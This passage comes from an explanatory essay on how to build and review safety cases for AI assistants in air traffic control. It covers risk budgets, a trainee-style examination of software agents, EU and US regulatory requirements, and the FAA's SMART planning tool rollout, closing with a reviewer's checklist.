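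A main claim for an assistant might be: "In this sector, at up to 40 aircraft an hour, controllers with the assistant will have fewer losses of separation per flight hour than controllers without it." This specifies the place, the traffic, the unit of risk and the alternative. Without those details, as in "The assistant is safe", it is hard to imagine what evidence could refute the claim.

### Four claims

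The main claim depends on four smaller ones, each of which has a tempting substitute.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Tempting substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is reliable enough alone | Its error rates on recorded traffic, for each class of conflict | One overall accuracy figure |
| Controllers perform well with it | Trials in which it is sometimes wrong | Trials in which it always works, or approval ratings |
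| The two seldom fail together | How often controllers miss the conflicts that the assistant misses | The product of two separate miss rates |
| Controllers cope when it is lost | Timed, unannounced drills at full traffic | A written fallback procedure |

A provider can combine the four in a single budget. Without an assistant, the hypothetical sector has 20,000 conflicts and 25 losses of separation a year. With one, a year might look like this (all figures are illustrative).

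| Situation | Conflicts | Share that controllers fail to resolve | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant flags the conflict | 19,700 | 0.05% | 10 |
| Assistant misses the conflict | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Assistant is out of service | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Controllers' own instructions cause the loss | – | – | 5 |
| Total | | | 18 |

The case looks good, with 18 losses against 25. A reviewer should ask which number would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. If the assistant missed twice as many conflicts, the total would rise only to 20. But if controllers failed to resolve 5% of the conflicts it misses, instead of 1%, the total would be 26, and if they failed to resolve 10% of conflicts during outages, it would be 27. The argument therefore depends mostly on how controllers handle 1.5% of conflicts, and a developer's accuracy tests provide no evidence about that.

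### What "a human remains responsible" establishes

Descriptions of new automated assistants often include an assurance that a person stays in charge. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet on its new traffic-planning tool, states that controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated".

When a safety case states that a person is responsible for the instructions sent to aircraft, a reviewer knows who has to answer for a loss of separation. If the design matches that statement, the software can't send an instruction by itself, which rules out some failures. The statement doesn't show how often the responsible person would notice that the software was wrong.

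The controller at Überlingen was responsible for both aircraft the whole time, but that responsibility did not make up for the disconnected telephone lines or the missing visual alert, which the controller did not know was missing. Similarly, if controllers accept 60% of an assistant's bad advice on hard conflicts, as in the earlier example, stating in the operations manual that they are responsible does not change that rate.

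A provider could reply that people take more care when they will have to answer for the result. This is plausible, since the participants in Strickland and colleagues' experiment, who had money at stake, used advice quite cautiously. But the reply is a prediction about behaviour, so the provider can test it in a simulator.

IFATCA's policy that controllers should be able to manage without their tools implies that a provider that makes controllers responsible must show that they can do the job. IFATCA has an interest in this principle because its members would take the blame. The principle is still sound, because assigning responsibility without checking ability determines who will be at fault but does not reduce the risk.

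### Grading software on the trainees' course

Most developers choose their own measures of success when testing the first claim, which is about the assistant alone. Carvell and colleagues instead put AI agents through the course that NATS, the main UK air traffic control provider, gives its new trainee controllers. They call this Machine Basic Training, and it is part of Project Bluebird, which NATS runs with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

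The course for human trainees lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway. Instructors grade trainees on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. The research team spent a year in workshops with controllers and instructors, adapting the course for software agents. They rebuilt the exercises in a digital copy of the airspace, let the agents practise on the training exercises, and held back the examination exercises, as the college does with human trainees.

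An agent's examination has these steps:

1. The agent controls three exercises of 30 minutes each while an instructor watches.
2. The instructor grades each competency in each exercise on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes down the reasons.
3. A certified assessor reads all the reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory.
4. The agent passes only if every competency is satisfactory.

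There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor can overlook a small isolated error but is likely to fail a candidate who keeps making the same one.

The researchers also checked the digital copy against the college's simulator by replaying trainees' instructions in the copy and comparing the aircraft's paths. On average, the sideways error was under 0.3 nautical miles and the vertical error under 40 feet. In the worst of the three exercises, 92% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 miles and 500 feet of their original paths. The team inspected the others by hand to make sure no conflict had appeared or disappeared.

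### Whether instructors agree

Such grades are useful only if different instructors would give similar ones. Carvell and colleagues mixed recordings of agents and human trainees, and at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs. The team measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone ranks the runs in the same order. W was 0.64, whereas it would average about 0.14 (1/7) if seven instructors ranked the runs at random.

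W converts into the average correlation between pairs of instructors:

average correlation = (m × W − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

For seven instructors this gives 0.58, very close to the 0.59 that Carvell and colleagues report. That is moderate agreement, clearly better than chance. More importantly, instructors were about as consistent judging software as judging people. This was far from certain, because an agent may solve a problem in a way that no trainee would.

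However, W measures only whether instructors put the runs in the same order. A strict instructor and a lenient one could agree perfectly on the order and disagree about who should pass. Carvell and colleagues partly address this by showing that most individual scores were close to the most common score. They did not compare assessors, who make the final decision, so we do not know how likely a second assessor would have been to reach a different verdict.

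### Safe in every run, and unsatisfactory on safety

The team examined two prototypes. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, instructors' comments and training materials. Falcon treats each aircraft's route as a series of points and levels, and searches for the combination that best meets its goals. Neither is the kind of trained neural network that many people now mean by AI, so the results are more informative about the examination than about how well such networks would do.

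| Agent and date | Good enough in | Not good enough in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The written reports helped Hawk's developers improve it. In January, the assessor noted that three aircraft had not reached the level agreed with the next sector, and that some plans seemed to overlook the wider situation. The developers changed Hawk so that it gave higher priority to reaching those levels, found conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed level.

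Instructors grade safety on whether a controller has ensured separation without relying on a second instruction, for example by clearing BAW123 only to 33,000 feet. An agent can therefore be marked down even if its aircraft stay separated. The assessor's comments record that both agents kept aircraft separated throughout, but the comments on Hawk also list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

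Instructors don't simply count losses of separation, but look for the habit that leads to them, because an examination is far too short to find rare failures. In three half-hour exercises, a second instruction was necessary seven times, or about once every 13 minutes. If that instruction failed to arrive in time on 1 occasion in 1,000 (an illustrative rate), and each failure led to a loss of separation, the agent would cause one about every 214 hours, or every nine days of continuous work. Yet it would complete a 90-minute examination without a loss more than 99% of the time.

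The second instruction can fail even when software is responsible for issuing it. Software won't get distracted and forget it, as a controller might, and can recalculate every few seconds, so a future standard for agents might reasonably differ in detail from the one for people. But the radio may be blocked, the pilot may respond slowly, the wind may change, or the software may stop. If an agent fails after clearing BAW123 to 34,000 feet, the controller who takes over has to find the conflict, whereas a clearance to 33,000 feet would have kept the two aircraft apart.

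### What the examination leaves out

Carvell and colleagues are clear that the course covers the fundamentals and not the full job. They put communication and human factors out of scope, along with some parts of the other competencies:

- Instructions reach the aircraft through the simulator's software, so the agent doesn't have to speak to pilots or catch a wrong readback.
- The team fixes the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so the agent can't solve a conflict by negotiating with them.
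- The simulator updates the flight strips automatically.
- The agent doesn't have to check that an arriving aircraft's reported altitude is correct.
- The team can switch off the wind if an agent can't handle it.

The accidents described earlier began in several of these places. The misheard call at LaGuardia and the missed instruction near Washington could not happen in this examination.

Three exercises are also a small sample. The developers revised Hawk using comments on its first examination. If the second examination used the same three exercises, some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises. A reviewer should ask for results on exercises that neither the agent nor its developers have seen.

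Even a satisfactory grade in everything would support only the first of the four claims, because the agent works alone. A controller might work badly with an agent that had passed, or well with one that had failed on coordination. A pass would also have no legal effect. The course follows UK rules for training people, and people who complete it still need further training before they can handle real traffic. Carvell and colleagues plan to release an open training sector and to talk to the regulator about a more formal scheme for software.

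### What regulators ask for

In the European Union, providers must make a safety argument before they change how they work. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 treats people, procedures and equipment as one system, which suits an assistant because introducing one usually changes all three. The provider identifies the hazards, sets safety criteria, and gives a complete, documented argument that the changed system will meet those criteria and continue to do so. The authority then decides whether to review the change. The UK kept this regulation when it left the EU, and the Civil Aviation Authority applies it.

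Continuing to meet the criteria is particularly hard for an assistant. Controllers' unaided skills can fade, traffic can grow and the developer can update the software, so an argument that was valid at introduction may become invalid without anyone deciding to change anything. A good safety case therefore states which measurements would show that it no longer holds.

The regulation does not single out AI. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in a 2024 concept paper, which sorts applications into three levels. The examples here fit those levels approximately.

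| EASA level | How people and software share the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | The software informs or suggests, and the person decides | The go-around label |
| 2: human-AI teaming | The software also decides or acts, under the person's direction or supervision | The tower prototype that changes the runway order unless the controller objects |
| 3: advanced automation | The software decides and acts with little or no supervision | An agent that runs a quiet sector alone at night |

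The paper covers levels 1 and 2. It sets out the evidence developers should provide about the training data, the learning process and human factors, including whether the software gives explanations people can use and how people and the software divide tasks. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

The levels are a sensible way to decide how much evidence to demand, but they describe how the designer intends people to use the software. A controller who accepts every suggestion without checking is using a level 1 assistant as something closer to level 3. Before agreeing that a tool belongs in the lowest level, a reviewer should therefore ask how often controllers accept its bad advice.

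In a letter, lawmakers in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) name the documents that a U.S. reviewer would expect to see. Under the safety management system of the FAA's air traffic branch, staff analyse the risk of a change and sign a Safety Risk Management Document. The FAA can also make a formal In-Service Decision before a system enters operational use.

The White House budget office sets further requirements in memorandum M-25-21, which classes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before they deploy it, assess its impact with an independent review, and train its operators. If an agency decides a system is not high-impact, it must record that decision in writing. These rules at least make it easy to check whether an agency has the required documents.

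### A live case: SMART

The lawmakers wrote about SMART, the FAA's planning tool, which began limited operations around Washington on September 21, 2026. A safety case has to start from a fixed description of the system, but officials have described SMART in different ways. In April, according to Travel Tomorrow, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that a controller would get a notice that a slight change to one aircraft's path could prevent a conflict up to two hours ahead, which would make SMART an assistant for keeping aircraft apart.

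By June, the description of SMART had changed. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced a contract with Air Space Intelligence for two connected systems. FMDS will supply the data that managers at the FAA's national Command Center use to balance traffic against capacity. SMART, an addition to FMDS, coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart. In this account, the "conflicts" that SMART looks for seem to be mostly clashes between schedules and capacity, such as too many flights due at one airport in the same hour.

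Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reports that the FAA's SMART tool combines about 200 data streams, including weather, traffic flow and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead. FAA staff must review its recommendations. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, writes that officials at the Command Center pass the recommendations on to controllers at towers and other facilities, who can follow or ignore them.

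This arrangement gives two people a chance to catch a bad recommendation, but their checks may not be independent. A controller may find it harder to reject advice that the Command Center has already endorsed than advice that comes straight from a computer. The lawmakers asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after their local managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records these overrides. Without a record, nobody could later measure how often the second check works.

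### Who says what about it

The FAA's position is that people make the decisions, with advice from SMART. "We'll make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools", FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Reuters, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. In the FAA's announcement, Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, called the software "commercially proven technology" and said it already helps major airlines. This is some evidence that the software can plan flights efficiently, but weak evidence about controllers' work, because an airline plans only its own flights, while the FAA's plans shape the traffic in every sector.

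The controllers' union, NATCA, told FLYING that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART, according to Daleo (2026), in *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*. Major airlines, by contrast, took an active part. The union's absence makes claims about how controllers perform with SMART hard to accept without published trials, although the FAA could have recruited individual controllers to test the tool.

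The head of the airlines' trade association praised the programme in June, but the lawmakers' letter quotes airline officials who thought the tool was not yet ready to "immediately transform flight operations". Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reports that other critics say the $875 million effort won't solve the bigger problems of air traffic control. This criticism is about priorities and could be right even if SMART were perfectly safe.

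*Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the tool. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports, and that some front-line staff had heard of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that one of the lawmakers, Don Beyer, had talked to Bedford a week earlier, which eased some of his worries. He still joined the request, so a private explanation was evidently not a substitute for the safety and testing reports.

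The lawmakers also warned that decisions in air traffic control are "literally a matter of life or death", which overstates how directly an error by a planning tool leads to harm. SMART works at one of the earliest barriers, the balancing of demand and capacity, and a bad recommendation would still have to get past the planner, the controller, the alerts and the cockpit systems before it caused a collision. The FAA can reasonably argue that SMART needs less evidence than an agent that issues clearances, but SMART still needs some for each of the four claims, and there is little in the public record.

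| Claim | What the FAA has made public | What a reviewer would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| SMART alone | It uses about 200 data streams and updates its forecasts through the day | Its forecast errors by weather and time ahead, beside those of the existing tools |
| People with SMART | Staff review the recommendations and may reject them | How often they reject good and bad ones, and what training they had |
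| Joint failures | Controllers keep aircraft separated | How often a wrong forecast gets past the reviewers and overloads a sector |
| Loss of SMART | It works alongside existing FAA systems | Results of a shutdown drill on a busy day with storms |

The last row matters more because SMART is part of FMDS. If a fault stopped both, managers would lose the recommendations and the data they need to work without them. The UK's flight-planning failure of August 2023 showed that a backup can fail quickly when it shares software and data with the main system.

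None of this shows that SMART is unsafe or that the FAA did not test it. The FAA may have a complete, signed safety document that it has not released, but nobody outside the agency can review it until it is released.

### An evaluation that the rollout overtook

The Washington launch on September 21 was to begin a 90-day evaluation before wider deployment, according to the lawmakers' letter, so the evaluation would have ended on December 20. On November 11, 51 days into that period, Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, reported that the FAA was expanding SMART to the airspace of all 22 US en-route centres. On November 24, House Democrats were still asking for details of its testing, training and oversight, according to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*.

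The FAA may have seen good results early, but a trial can determine whether a rollout goes ahead only if the provider says beforehand what result would stop it, and waits for the results before expanding. The lawmakers had asked in October which measurements the FAA would use to judge whether the evaluation had succeeded. Expanding to the whole country also removes the easiest comparison, between centres with the tool and similar centres without it.

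Ninety days was too short to settle the question by counting losses of separation. At the hypothetical sector's rate of 25 a year, evaluators would expect about 6 in that time, and a count of 6 is compatible with any yearly rate from about 9 to 53. The evaluators need to count something that happens more often and that a planning tool can plausibly change.

### How a planning tool reaches the controller

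The number of aircraft in a sector is a good candidate. As an illustration, suppose that a controller can safely handle 40 aircraft an hour, and that traffic managers plan for fewer because their forecasts are uncertain. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the share of hours with too much traffic depends on the gap between the plan and the limit, divided by the standard deviation of the errors.

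| Situation | Planned per hour | Typical forecast error | Hours above 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing forecasts | 34 | 4 | 7% |
| Better forecasts, same plan | 34 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Better forecasts, plan raised to 37 | 37 | 2 | 7% |
| Better forecasts, plan raised to 38 | 38 | 2 | 16% |
| Plan of 37, storm makes forecasts as poor as before | 37 | 4 | 23% |

The software is equally accurate in the middle three rows. With it, overload almost disappears if managers keep the old plan, but becomes more than twice as common as before if they raise the plan by four aircraft an hour. The FAA intends to use at least some of the improvement to handle more traffic, since it lists more airspace capacity among the benefits of the two systems. Even at a plan of 37 aircraft an hour, where overload is no more common than before, the controller has to keep apart about 18% more pairs of aircraft that could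 meet.

The final row shows why the lawmakers asked about severe weather and outages. A provider that uses its margin because forecasts are usually good has less left when they are bad. This is the same capacity trap, even though the tool never gives advice on separation.

A 90-day evaluation could detect such a change. At 16 busy hours a day, it would cover 1,440 busy hours in each sector. An overload rate of 7% would mean about 100 overloaded hours and a rate of 16% about 230, a difference too large to be due to chance.

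The tool could also change which conflicts controllers see. The FAA says the current system leaves large amounts of airspace unused, and SMART is meant to find more efficient routes. Flights that leave the usual routes will cross in unfamiliar places, where a controller's experience of the sector helps less. If plans also change late, controllers will have another instruction to give and another readback to check each time an aircraft already in the air is rerouted. But fewer sudden surges would give controllers more time for every conflict, and this could easily be the largest effect. The FAA could find out by comparing sectors' records before and after the launch.

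### A checklist for the reviewer

- Does the main claim name the sector, the traffic level, the unit of risk and the alternative?
- Does the description of the assistant match what controllers receive on their displays, and does a software update reopen the case?
- Are the assistant's errors broken down by class of conflict or by weather, on cases that its developers had not seen?
- Did working controllers, including some who had no part in the design, use it while it was wrong?
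- Is there a measured rate at which people miss what the assistant misses? If the case multiplies two averages, send it back.
- Has the provider switched the assistant off without warning, at the traffic level it plans to accept, and timed the recovery?
- Wherever the case relies on a person's responsibility or authority to override, does it also give the rate at which that person catches errors?
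- Which single number, if it were wrong by a factor of five, would reverse the conclusion, and how good is the evidence for it?
- What result would stop the rollout, who decides, and did they write it down before the trial began?
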